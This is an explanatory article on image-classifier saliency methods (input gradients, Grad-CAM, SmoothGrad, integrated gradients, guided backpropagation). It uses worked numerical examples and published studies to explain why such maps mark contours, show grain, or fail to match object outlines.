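# Gradient-based saliency maps and class activation maps compared with the true outlines of objects

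## What do saliency maps show, and what does it mean to compare them with an object?

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a label, such as "greyhound" or "soup bowl". A saliency map scores each location in the photograph by its importance to the classifier's output, and people usually view it as a heatmap laid over the photograph. Researchers make these maps to learn which part of an image led to the label. Some also use them to locate the object, reasoning that a classifier that recognises a dog probably does so from the dog's pixels.

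The maps take two main forms. Pixel-level maps score every pixel and often resemble a grainy drawing of edges. Class activation maps highlight a blurry region that covers part of an object or extends past it. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* shows both for a photograph of a dog with a book, which a network called VGG-16 labelled "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. The pixel-level maps marked the dog and, oddly, some areas around the book, while the class activation map marked only the book. *Saliency Maps* concludes that nobody can say which map is right, because no ground truth exists for an explanation. Anyone can draw and check the dog's outline, which makes outlines an attractive standard for judging saliency maps, but matching an outline is not a measure of whether an explanation is correct.

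In research on human vision, "saliency" has an older meaning, and a saliency map marks where people look first in a picture. Researchers record viewers' eye movements and train a network to predict them, using the recorded gaze as the correct answer. *Understanding and Visualizing Deep Visual Saliency Models* (2019) treats such networks separately from image classifiers. Everything below concerns maps that explain a classifier.

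### From pixels to a class score

Researchers devised most of these maps for convolutional neural networks. A colour image enters such a network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, and the first layer slides a set of small filters over the grid. Each filter is a block of weights, 27 of them if it spans 3 × 3 pixels and all three colours. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products. The weights stay the same everywhere, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge in one corner responds to the same edge in any other. The grid of a filter's responses is called its feature map. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a textbook that Birchfield says an AI model wrote, notes that the first filters of trained networks often come to resemble edge or blob detectors, whatever the network's task. Later layers filter the previous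 layer's feature maps, and their responses tend to track larger patterns such as parts of objects.

A rectifier (ReLU) between the filtering steps replaces negative responses with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Pooling shrinks the grid, most commonly by keeping only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, which halves the height and width. Moving the filter two positions at a time, called a stride of two, has a similar effect. After several such steps, a 224 × 224 image has become a stack of feature maps with perhaps 14 × 14 or 7 × 7 cells each. Each cell corresponds to a patch of the image 16 or 32 pixels wide, but responds to a larger area.

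The final layer combines the feature maps into one number per class, called the class score or logit. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, so a class's probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fall. Saliency methods usually start from the score, which concerns only one class.

Engineers train the network by showing it labelled images and adjusting the weights until the right class tends to get the highest score. A standard training set, drawn from the ImageNet collection, has about 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. The adjustments rely on backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus from the output back towards the input. The derivative of the score with respect to an early value is found by multiplying the derivatives of the steps along each route between the two, then adding the products.

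A network with a single pixel *x* and the score 2 × ReLU(3*x* − 1) shows the procedure. At *x* = 1, the rectifier receives 2 and passes it on, so the derivative of the score with respect to the pixel is 2 × 1 × 3 = 6. At *x* = 0, the rectifier receives −1 and outputs zero, so the derivative is 2 × 0 × 3 = 0. Max pooling similarly blocks the signal everywhere except at the position that held the largest value. Training uses such derivatives to change the weights, while a saliency method keeps the weights fixed and either follows the derivatives back to the pixels or stops at the last feature maps.

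### Two kinds of map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, mapped the input gradient, which is the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel value. For a colour image, the map keeps the largest gradient magnitude among each pixel's three colour values. A pixel is bright if a small change to it would change the score a lot. One backward pass through the network produces the whole map at full resolution. Simonyan and colleagues expected the bright pixels to coincide with the object's location and entered the maps in a competition for locating objects. They also warned that a map might capture only the most discriminative part of an object, the part that best separates its class from others.

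Class activation maps are built from a network's last feature maps. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) multiplied each of these feature maps by the classifier's weight for the chosen class, added them up, and enlarged the result to the size of the image. This method requires a particular final layer. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) replaced the weights with averaged gradients, which made the method work on many more networks. They chose the last convolutional layer as the best compromise between information about class and about position. The resulting map is no finer than that layer's grid, which was 14 × 14 cells in the networks they used.

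Selvaraju and colleagues compared the two kinds of map on a picture of a cat and a dog. A modified form of the gradient gave sharp detail but nearly the same map for either animal. Grad-CAM highlighted the cat when they chose the cat class and the dog when they chose the dog class, but its map was too coarse to show that the cat's stripes mattered. Many more methods have appeared since then. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers, some of which extend the idea to transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and relate the patches to one another.

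### Turning a map into a region

An annotator records where an object is with either a bounding box or a mask. A bounding box is the smallest upright rectangle around the object, and it nearly always includes some background. A mask marks each pixel with a one if it belongs to the object and a zero otherwise. Making either takes far more effort than labelling the whole image, so researchers are interested in weakly supervised localisation, which tries to locate objects with a model trained only on image labels.

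A saliency map has no border, so researchers have to give it one before comparing it with a box or a mask. The raw values also differ greatly from image to image. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) describes two common ways to put them on one scale. Max normalisation divides every value by the largest in the map. Min-max normalisation first subtracts the smallest value, so that the map runs from zero to one. The researcher then picks a threshold and keeps every location at or above it. Zhou and colleagues kept values above 20% of the maximum, took the largest connected patch and drew a box around it. Selvaraju and colleagues did the same at 15%.

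The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two regions share divided by the area that they cover together. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the regions do not touch. Here is an invented map on a 4 × 4 image, with the six cells of the object in bold:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Row 2 | 3 | **12** | **9** | 2 |
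| Row 3 | 2 | **6** | **5** | 3 |
| Row 4 | 2 | **3** | **2** | 2 |

With min-max normalisation, a threshold of 0.2 corresponds to a raw value of 4. Four cells pass, all on the object, so the IoU is 4/6, or 0.67. With max normalisation of the same map, a threshold of 0.2 corresponds to a raw value of 2.4. Nine cells pass, five on the object. Those nine cells and the object together cover ten cells, so the IoU drops to 5/10, or 0.50. A box around the nine cells covers the entire image, and its IoU with the object's box is 6/16, or 0.38.

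IoU also favours large regions in some cases. If the threshold rises to 0.5 with min-max normalisation, only the two brightest cells survive. Both lie on the object, but their IoU is 0.33, lower than the score for marking the whole image. To correct this, *SL-CBM* (2026) proposes a "compact" IoU, which divides the overlap by the area of the map's region alone. On that measure the two bright cells score 1 and the whole image still scores 0.38. But the measure does not penalise missing parts of the object, so a single bright cell anywhere on it would also score 1.

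### Locating an object and explaining a label

The classifier was trained only to name the object, not to outline it. Choe and colleagues use photographs of ducks to show how much the two tasks can differ. Ducks are often on water, and the water in such pictures covers far more pixels than the feet. A patch of water may therefore be better evidence for the label "duck" than a patch of foot. Suppose that a classifier has learned exactly how probable the label is given each patch, and that its map shows those probabilities exactly. Any threshold low enough to include the feet will also include the water, so no threshold recovers the duck's outline, even though the classifier and the map are both correct.

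A map can disagree with an outline because a grid of 14 × 14 cells is too coarse to follow a shape such as a dog's leg, whatever the network used. In other cases the disagreement accurately reflects how the classifier works. In a small demonstration in Birchfield's textbook, a network learned to tell cats from cars using a training set in which every car picture had a white 5 × 5 square in the top-left corner. The network scored 98% on test pictures with the square and 63% on pictures without it. On the pictures with the square, the gradient map peaked inside the square 96% of the time and Grad-CAM did so 100% of the time. A comparison with the car's outline would count those peaks as misses, even though they correctly showed what the network relied on. Sometimes the disagreement comes from neither the map nor the classifier, as when a different normalisation lowered the score in the table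 from 0.67 to 0.50.

Outside such staged cases, it can be hard to establish why a map and an object don't match. For *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell three types of brain tumour apart on 3,064 MRI slices, on which radiologists had outlined the tumours. For pituitary tumours, accuracy stayed above 94% under both training methods they tried, but the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the tumour less than 13% of the time. Earlier work on the same images had shown that tumour type can be predicted from information outside the tumour, such as the surrounding anatomy and the choice of slice. The networks may have used such cues, and the coarse Grad-CAM maps may also have peaked in the wrong place. Akter and colleagues say that their results do not establish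 whether features outside the tumour contributed to the predictions.

Plausibility is how well a saliency map agrees with what a person expects, such as the object's outline. Faithfulness is how well the map reflects what the classifier used. IoU with an outline measures plausibility, not faithfulness. Researchers test faithfulness by changing the image and watching the output, for instance by deleting pixels in order of their saliency and recording how fast the class probability falls. These tests also have weaknesses, because the result depends on what replaces the deleted pixels and the altered images may be unlike anything in the training set.

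The two measurements can also rank the same methods differently. In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026), a new kind of map beat three class activation methods on photographs of birds and pets, both in deletion tests and in the reverse test of restoring pixels. But one of the three, Score-CAM, overlapped best with the animals' masks. The paper attributes this to the new maps concentrating on small discriminative regions, which can matter to the decision without covering the whole animal.

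## Why does a plain input gradient mark contours, and why is it grainy?

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the products, so the size of a weight shows how much its pixel counts. A convolutional network is not linear, but a linear function can stand in for it close to any particular image. Simonyan and colleagues based their map on this approximation, the first-order Taylor expansion of the class score. For a class score S and an image I₀, it is

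S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

Here w holds one derivative for every colour value in the image, and b is a constant. The map keeps the largest |w| among a pixel's three colours, so derivatives of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 give a value of 0.5. This removes the minus sign, so a bright spot on the map can be a pixel where a higher colour value would lower the score.

The approximation holds only for small changes. In a network of filters, rectifiers and max pooling, it is exact until a change switches a rectifier on or off, or moves the largest value in a pooling block to another cell. After that, the derivatives can be quite different. The map therefore shows the effect of changing a pixel slightly, which may differ from the effect of removing it.

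### How contrast filters produce an outline

A pixel's gradient is a sum over all paths from the pixel to the score, and each path contributes a product of derivatives. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) separates the factors in each product into filter weights, which are constant after training, and the derivatives of rectifiers and max pooling, which act as gates that open or close depending on the image. A single closed gate makes the product zero, so that path adds nothing to the gradient.

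Backpropagating through a convolution is itself a convolution, with the filter flipped. Suppose a filter with weights (−1, +1) slides along a row of pixels. At position 3 it covers pixels 3 and 4, and at position 4 it covers pixels 4 and 5. If both gates are open, pixel 4 receives +1 from position 3, where it is on the right, and −1 from position 4, where it is on the left.

Some of a network's first filters detect edges. Over a patch of even colour, their positive and negative weights cancel, so the rectifier passes on little or nothing. At an edge with the right orientation, the response is large and the rectifier passes it on. The paths that can carry the gradient back to the input are therefore concentrated at edges, even before later layers combine those edges into shapes.

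A row of six pixels can show the effect. Pixels 4 to 6 are the object and have the value 1, and the background pixels are 0. The network applies one filter and then a ReLU, and its score is the sum of the results.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** | **1** | **1** |
| Gradient with filter (−1, +1) | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient with filter (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

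The filter (−1, +1) gives the responses 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 at its five positions. The ReLU passes a gradient only at position 3, because its derivative is usually set to zero when its input is exactly zero. Only pixels 3 and 4, one on each side of the boundary, therefore have a non-zero gradient. If we keep every pixel with a non-zero gradient, the resulting region shares one pixel with the object and their union contains four, so the IoU is 1/4.

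The filter (1, 1) adds neighbouring pixels instead of comparing them. Its responses are 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, so three gates are open and the gradient covers the whole object plus one pixel of background, giving an IoU of 3/4. The object, the score and the method of drawing the map are the same in both cases, so the change of filter alone turns the map from an outline into a filled region.

The gradient can be zero even where a gate is open. On a smooth ramp with the values 0, 1, 2, 3, the filter (−1, +1) responds at every position, yet the gradient is −1, 0, 0, +1. Each inner pixel receives +1 from one position and −1 from the next, which cancel. In a real network, later layers give different positions different weights, so the cancellation is rarely complete. Fur, stripes and other textures also contain many small edges, so the inside of an object is seldom completely dark.

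### An interior that matters but stays dark

In the contrast example, pixels 5 and 6 are dark in the saliency map, and setting both to zero would indeed leave the score intact. But a pixel can also be dark when the score depends on it. For example, if the score is the sum of pixels 4 to 6, capped at 1, the signal above gives a sum of 3. A slight change to any pixel leaves the score at 1, so the gradient is zero everywhere, but erasing the object would drop the score to 0. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls this gradient saturation, in which a feature can change the prediction substantially but have a gradient near zero because the function is locally flat.

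Simonyan and colleagues used a separate colour-based method to extend the bright pixels into a region, because their maps might miss parts of an object. This addresses the object's extent, but it doesn't show whether the bright pixels were the important ones.

In *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation* (2019), Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues tested gradients on images where they knew which part of the background mattered. They trained segmentation networks, which label every pixel, on handwritten digits over textured backgrounds. One digit always appeared with a particular texture in either the upper or the lower half of the picture. The networks learned this link and segmented that digit less well in test images without the texture.

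Hoyer and colleagues measured how much of the saliency outside the digit fell in the half with the informative texture. For plain gradients the share was about 0.5, no better than guessing. A method that searches for the smallest piece of background needed to preserve the prediction scored above 0.9. The gradient results also varied a lot with the choice of texture, which they attributed to the gradient's sensitivity to high-frequency patterns. The models were not image classifiers, but the result fits the arithmetic above, since a busy texture can produce large gradients for reasons unrelated to its importance.

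### Grain from max pooling and strides

Gradient maps of photographs are also speckled, with bright and dark pixels side by side on surfaces that look uniform. A Fourier transform can measure this by describing a map as a sum of waves. Gradual changes appear as low frequencies and pixel-to-pixel speckle as high ones.

In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) computed the average spectrum of saliency maps for 1,000 images. They averaged over all directions at each frequency and fitted a straight line to the result. The more steeply the line falls, the less fine detail the maps have. Maps from input gradients had more high-frequency content than maps from black-box methods, which alter the image and record how the output changes. Grad-CAM maps fell in between.

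To find the source of the grain, Muzellec and colleagues followed the gradient backwards through ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, and saw a checkerboard pattern appear after it passed back through max pooling. To see why, suppose a gradient of 1 arrives at every cell of a pooled map. Max pooling sends each 1 to the cell that held the largest value in its 2 × 2 block and nothing to the other three, so the even gradient breaks up into dots. Average pooling would send 0.25 to all four cells, which keeps the gradient even.

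Strides can cause a similar unevenness. If a filter is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time, every second pixel lies under two filter positions and the others lie under only one.

When Muzellec and colleagues replaced the max pooling and strided convolutions in ResNet50 with average pooling, the gradient's high-frequency content dropped clearly, although some remained. An untrained ResNet50 had gradients with much the same frequency profile as the trained network's, which suggests that the high frequencies come from the architecture rather than from anything learned from images. VGG16 gave similar results. Its max pooling added less high-frequency content with a stride of one than with a stride of two, and increasing the stride from two to four made no significant difference.

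Muzellec and colleagues note that the fitted slopes are not comparable between blocks of a network because the maps differ in size. The jump in slope from one block to the next is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Comparing max and average pooling at the same depth avoids this problem.

### Filtering out the high frequencies

If the grain is an artefact, removing it should improve the map. Muzellec and colleagues filtered the high frequencies out of the gradient, a procedure they call FORGrad. For each combination of network and saliency method, they chose the cut-off frequency that gave the highest faithfulness score on 1,280 ImageNet images, then tested that cut-off on other images.

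Their faithfulness score is the result of the insertion test, which restores pixels to a blank image in order of saliency, minus the result of the deletion test. The score is high when restoring the most salient pixels quickly recovers the class prediction and removing them quickly weakens it. For the plain gradient on ResNet50, filtering raised the score from 0.18 to 0.28. Grad-CAM scored 0.31 without filtering.

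Some of this gain is to be expected, because Muzellec and colleagues tuned the cut-off to the same score that they reported. They also tested the maps with μFidelity, which blanks random sets of pixels and checks whether the drop in the model's score matches the saliency of those pixels. The filtered gradient did no better on this measure, scoring 0.39 against 0.40 for the unfiltered gradient. The researchers attribute this to a bias in the measure, citing a control in which meaningless maps of scattered dots scored 0.31 and meaningless smooth blobs scored 0.14. The filtered maps were also more stable when the researchers added noise to the image, although they had not tuned the cut-off for stability.

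*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) has since applied the filter to the gradient-based methods in its comparison. But in the examples that Muzellec and colleagues show, lowering the cut-off turns speckle into larger patches and eventually into a diffuse glow. Thin contours, like speckle, are made of high frequencies, so a filter strong enough to remove the speckle also removes the crisp lines that made the gradient look like a drawing of the object. The result is closer to the blobs of a class activation map.

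### Is the grain noise?

Muzellec and colleagues think it is. As evidence, they used the gradient in a Taylor expansion to predict the network's output after a small change to the image. The filtered gradient predicted it almost as well as the full one. Shuffled, zeroed and random gradients did worse.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue instead that a grainy gradient reflects sharp transitions in the function the network computes, and that ReLU networks do rely on very fine detail, sometimes on individual pixels. To test the link, they trained otherwise identical networks with versions of ReLU that replace the kink at zero with a smooth bend. They used four image sets, with ten random seeds for each. In every set, networks with sharper bends had gradients with more high-frequency content on average.

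Some of the spectra also rose at the highest frequencies. Mehrpanah and colleagues suspect that this comes from the network's reliance on object edges, because the rise was missing for CIFAR-10, a set of small images with less distinct edges. If they are right, the finest detail in a gradient map is partly contour and partly grain.

The two explanations for the grain are compatible, since rectifiers and pooling layers are both parts of the architecture. The disagreement is about whether the grain is informative. The untrained ResNet50 had learned nothing about dogs or bowls, yet its gradients were grainy too, which is a good reason not to read meaning into individual specks. But Mehrpanah and colleagues are right that a smoothed map describes a smoothed substitute for the network. If a trained classifier's score does jump when a few pixels change, a map without grain does not show it.

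### SmoothGrad

The maps that Simonyan and colleagues published were already averages of ten, computed on cropped and mirrored versions of each picture. In *SmoothGrad* (2017), Smilkov and colleagues averaged over noisy copies instead. For an image x, they computed

(1/n) × [∇S(x + noise₁) + … + ∇S(x + noiseₙ)]

with fresh random noise in every copy. According to the review *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021), they found that noise of about 10–20% of the image's range of pixel values gave sharper maps. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses about 50 copies and explains why the method works: the gradient of a ReLU network can differ greatly between two images that look the same to a person and get the same label. Fluctuations that change sign from copy to copy cancel out, while a gradient that recurs in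 most copies survives.

An edge usually recurs across the noisy copies, so SmoothGrad tends to keep contours and clean up the surfaces between them, but it does not fill those surfaces in. In the six-pixel example, if the contrast filter's gate opens only when its response exceeds 0.5, and each pixel receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, all five gates stay unchanged in about 999 copies out of 1,000. The average gradient is therefore still close to −1 at pixel 3, +1 at pixel 4 and zero elsewhere.

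The noise level also affects what the map shows. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, start from the fact that differentiation magnifies rapid ripples. Adding 0.01 × sin(1000x) to a score changes the score by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 10. Averaging over noise suppresses the fastest ripples. Together, differentiation and averaging let through a middle band of frequencies that depends on the noise level. They prove that a version of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients can give contradictory results at different noise levels. "Frequency" here means how rapidly the score varies with a pixel's value, not how fine the detail is across the picture, though they find that the two tend to go together.

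Adding noise can also introduce errors. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of the speckle left in SmoothGrad maps to noisy copies of the image with pixel values outside the valid range. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* finds that, in convolutional networks, input noise shifts parts of the gradient map sideways. Averaging these maps pixel by pixel would blur a contour.

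### Integrated gradients and multiplication by the input

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image, often a black one, to the real picture. It then multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between the picture and the baseline at that pixel.

This can recover an interior that the plain gradient misses because of saturation. In the example with the capped score, the three object pixels brighten together from 0 to 1, and their sum reaches the cap a third of the way along. Each pixel has a gradient of 1 up to that point and 0 after it. The average is 1/3, so each object pixel gets a value of 1/3 and the background gets 0. The values add up to 1, which is how much the score rises between the black image and the picture. This property is called completeness.

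But integrated gradients cannot mark an object's interior if the network responds only to edges. With the filter (−1, +1), the average gradient along the path is still −1 at pixel 3 and +1 at pixel 4. Multiplying by the input then removes pixel 3, because that pixel is black, and leaves only pixel 4, a bright pixel at the object's border.

Multiplying the plain gradient by the input takes less computation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes this method as integrated gradients with a black baseline and one step. With the filter (1, 1), the gradients 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1 become 0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 1, which removes the spill and gives an IoU of 1.

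The perfect match depends on the object being the bright part. If the same network receives a dark object on a bright background, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, the gradients are 1, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0 and the products are 1, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0. The map now covers all of the background and none of the object. Many networks, including the one Simonyan and colleagues used, take images with the average colour subtracted, so pixels of average colour vanish from the map instead of black ones.

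Multiplying the map by the picture can copy the picture's own shapes into it, which makes the map look better without making it more faithful. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour tested integrated gradients on ImageNet with and without this multiplication. The maps looked better with it, but their deletion score, a measure of faithfulness, worsened from 0.182 to 0.204.

Muzellec and colleagues applied their filter to all of these methods on ResNet50, along with SquareGrad, which averages squared gradients over noisy copies:

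| Method | Faithfulness without filter | Faithfulness with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| SquareGrad | 0.36 | 0.36 |

SmoothGrad gained the most from filtering, so averaging over noise evidently leaves a lot of spatial grain. How much filtering helps also depends on the test. When Muzellec and colleagues filled the deleted areas with random noise instead of a constant value, SmoothGrad rose only from 0.18 to 0.21 and integrated gradients from 0.06 to 0.07.

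### Vision transformers

The same filter did little for the plain gradient on ViT, a vision transformer, where faithfulness went from 0.09 to 0.10. Such networks have no max pooling, but their gradients are not clean either. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, explain this with the product rule of calculus. A transformer layer multiplies its input by weights that themselves depend on the input. Reduced to a single number, the layer computes a(x) × x, and its derivative is

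a(x) + a′(x) × x

The term a(x) is the weight that the layer applies, and the other term reflects how that weight would change if the input changed. If a(x) is 1 plus the small ripple 0.01 × sin(1000x), then near x = 1 the weight stays between 0.99 and 1.01, while the other term swings between roughly −10 and +10, so the gradient comes almost entirely from the ripple.

Transformer gradients can also show a grid. The network applies the same learned weights to each of its square patches, which are often 16 × 16 pixels. Wróbel and colleagues find grid-like patterns that change little between images and remain visible in SmoothGrad and integrated gradients maps. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) describes a fine texture in the gradient maps of Swin, a transformer that processes the image in local windows. The paper reports, from visual inspection rather than measurement, that the texture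 lines up with the windows.

Wróbel and colleagues' method, DAVE, discards the second term of the derivative, averages what remains over slightly rotated and noisy copies of the image, and multiplies the result by the input. Averaging over rotations weakens patterns tied to the patch grid but preserves those tied to the object, because only the latter turn with the image.

They tested the methods on four transformers by measuring how much of each map's total value fell inside the object's bounding box. A uniform map would score the share of the picture that the box fills, so the differences between methods are more informative than the scores themselves. On ViT-B, gradient times input put 55% of its total inside the box, SmoothGrad 56%, integrated gradients 59% and DAVE 79%. Across the four networks, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients scored within about 3 percentage points of gradient times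 input, while DAVE scored 13 to 23 points above it.

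## Why does guided backpropagation draw clear outlines, and do they explain the decision?

Guided backpropagation uses the same backward pass as the plain gradient, with one small change at the rectifiers. This removes most of the grain and much of the background, so the map looks like a line drawing of the photograph. An untrained network produces similar drawings, and a trained network produces nearly the same drawing for every class. The lines are therefore weak evidence of which features led the network to its label, though people may mistake them for those features because the drawing is easy to read.

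### Three rules at a rectifier

Let y be the value that a rectifier receives on the forward pass, and R the signal that reaches it on the backward pass, from the direction of the class score. In ordinary backpropagation R is the derivative of the score with respect to the rectifier's output, so a negative R means that a larger output would lower the score. Three methods differ in when they let R through:

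- The plain gradient passes R if y > 0.
- DeconvNet passes R if R > 0, whatever y was.
- Guided backpropagation passes R only if y > 0 and R > 0.

| y (forward) | R (backward) | Plain gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) explain where the rules came from in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used DeconvNet to trace a unit's response back to the pixels that excited it. Their method depends on max pooling, because it uses the network's record of which cell held the largest value in each block to decide where to send the signal. In 2014 Springenberg and colleagues built a network without max pooling, where DeconvNet would not work. They combined its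 rule with that of the plain gradient to make guided backpropagation, which also gave sharper pictures in networks with max pooling.

DeconvNet and guided backpropagation produce sharper pictures that are harder to interpret. Both discard part of the derivative at every rectifier, so their values no longer measure how the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. The discarded signals are also a kind of evidence, since they come from units that lower the class score.

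### How discarding negative signals brings back the picture

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, studied these rules in an untrained network. The network had one layer of filters, a rectifier, and a final layer with a separate output weight for each filter at each position. They drew all the weights at random from a normal distribution with mean zero, so any recognisable shape in the map must come from the picture or the architecture.

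The gradient at one patch of the image is a sum over the filters that fire there, meaning those with a positive response. Each filter contributes its weights multiplied by its output weight. A two-pixel patch with the values (1, 1) can show the difference between the rules. Suppose the network has two copies of each of four filters, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), one copy with output weight +1 and the other with −1. Only the copies of (1, 0) and (0, 1) fire on this patch.

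- The plain gradient adds (1, 0) and (0, 1) from the positive copies and subtracts them again for the negative copies, so the result is (0, 0).
- Guided backpropagation drops the negative copies and gets (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), which is the patch itself.
- DeconvNet also drops the negative copies, but it doesn't check which filters fired. It adds all four filters and gets (0, 0).

The patch (1, −1) makes (1, 0) and (0, −1) fire instead, and guided backpropagation returns (1, −1).

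With many random filters, the same thing happens on average. A filter fires on a patch y if its weights w point to the same side as y, so that w · y > 0. For each firing filter that leans to one side of y, another is equally likely to lean to the other side by the same amount. Their sideways parts cancel, but their parts along y add up. If the weights have standard deviation c, and filters that do not fire count as zero, the average is

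(c/√(2π)) × y/‖y‖

where ‖y‖ is the length of y, the square root of the sum of its squared values. The plain gradient multiplies each firing filter by an output weight that is as often negative as positive, so the average of the products is zero and only noise remains. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive output weights. Their average is positive, which leaves a sum that points along y. Overlapping all the patches then gives roughly the input picture, whichever class the researcher selects.

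The recovery is inexact because the formula contains y/‖y‖, which keeps each patch's pattern but discards its strength. In the small example, the patch (2, 2) makes the same two filters fire as (1, 1) and is also recovered as (1, 1). To get from these normalised patches to the picture, Nie and colleagues assume in their appendix that all patches have the same length, although real photographs have dark and bright patches. They also ignore the image border.

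Without that assumption, consider a row of pixels with the values 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3. Dividing each two-pixel patch by its length as a vector and adding up the overlaps gives 1.41 at pixel 2, 1.02 at pixel 3, 1.66 at pixel 4 and 1.41 at pixel 5. The dark and bright areas come out equal, with a dip and a peak at the boundary. By this calculation, guided backpropagation in a random network produces a copy of the picture with its brightness evened out and its edges emphasised.

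The noise averages out with fewer filters when each filter is small. Nie and colleagues estimate that the number of filters needed is proportional to p/ε², where p is the number of weights per filter and ε is the permitted error. For filters of 3 × 3 pixels and three colours, p is 27, and an error of 0.1 requires at most a few thousand filters. In a fully connected network, each hidden unit takes the entire image as input, so p is 150,528 for a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels. The same rule gives about 15 million units, ignoring constant factors.

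Nie and colleagues tested this on a photograph of a tabby cat. With a random convolutional network that had 256 filters of 7 × 7 pixels, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat, while the plain gradient and DeconvNet produced noise. With a random fully connected network that had 4,096 hidden units, all three methods produced noise. Even with 70,000 hidden units and the picture reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, the fully connected network's map was less clear than the one from a convolutional network with only 64 filters. Guided backpropagation therefore draws clear images partly because convolutional networks have small filters, which are present before any training.

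Adding max pooling to the random network made the cat appear under DeconvNet too. Max pooling sends the backward signal to the largest response in each block. That response is usually positive, so the signal mostly goes to filters that fired, a condition that DeconvNet's own rule does not check. In some blocks the largest response is not positive, and Nie and colleagues suggest that this causes the odd textures in DeconvNet maps. In a random VGG-16, a deeper network with max pooling, both DeconvNet and guided backpropagation reproduced the picture's fine detail, while the plain gradient still gave noise.

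### What training removes from the drawing

Trained filters respond to a limited range of patterns. Many in the first layer respond to edges, so a patch of plain wall or sky activates few of them and disappears from the map. Later layers remove more patches whose patterns they do not respond to. The resulting map is a partial copy of the picture, mainly its edges and textures.

To find which layers remove the background, Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into VGG-16 up to a chosen layer and left all later layers random. The more convolutional layers had trained weights, the more of the background vanished. Once the trained weights reached the first layer of the last convolutional block, loading them into the remaining layers made almost no difference. Those layers include the fully connected ones, which combine the features into class scores.

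They then did the reverse, randomising one layer of a fully trained network. With a random first layer, the map was blurry. With a random layer in the third or fifth block, the map was clean, but it showed much of the background in the first case and little in the second. The early layers therefore affect the map most.

So the map depends on training, and a trained network does more than trace every edge. Nie and colleagues compared guided backpropagation with a simple vertical-edge detector, which subtracts from each pixel its neighbour on the left. The results looked similar at first glance, but guided backpropagation left out background edges that the detector marked, and this omission is the part of the map that comes from training.

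### Nearly the same map for every class

An explanation of the label "dog" should differ from an explanation of "cat", even when both are in the same photograph. In the example with eight filters, reversing the sign of every output weight gives a class with the opposite evidence. Guided backpropagation still returns (1, 1), because half of the copies have positive weights either way.

For trained networks, Nie and colleagues argue that the units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer have very similar weight distributions, so the backward signals from any two of them produce nearly the same map. Similar distributions alone don't prove this, because two units can have the same mix of weights attached to different features, so the argument also depends on their experiments.

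For each of 10,000 ImageNet pictures, one of these experiments measured the distance between the maps for two randomly chosen classes. The average distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet, both in a trained VGG-16 and in an untrained one, which has not yet learned any classes. Two unrelated patterns of noise are also far apart. The large distance therefore shows that the gradient map changes with the class, but not that it marks the right pixels for each. The small distance for guided backpropagation is easier to interpret, since a map that hardly changes between classes cannot explain why the network preferred one of them.

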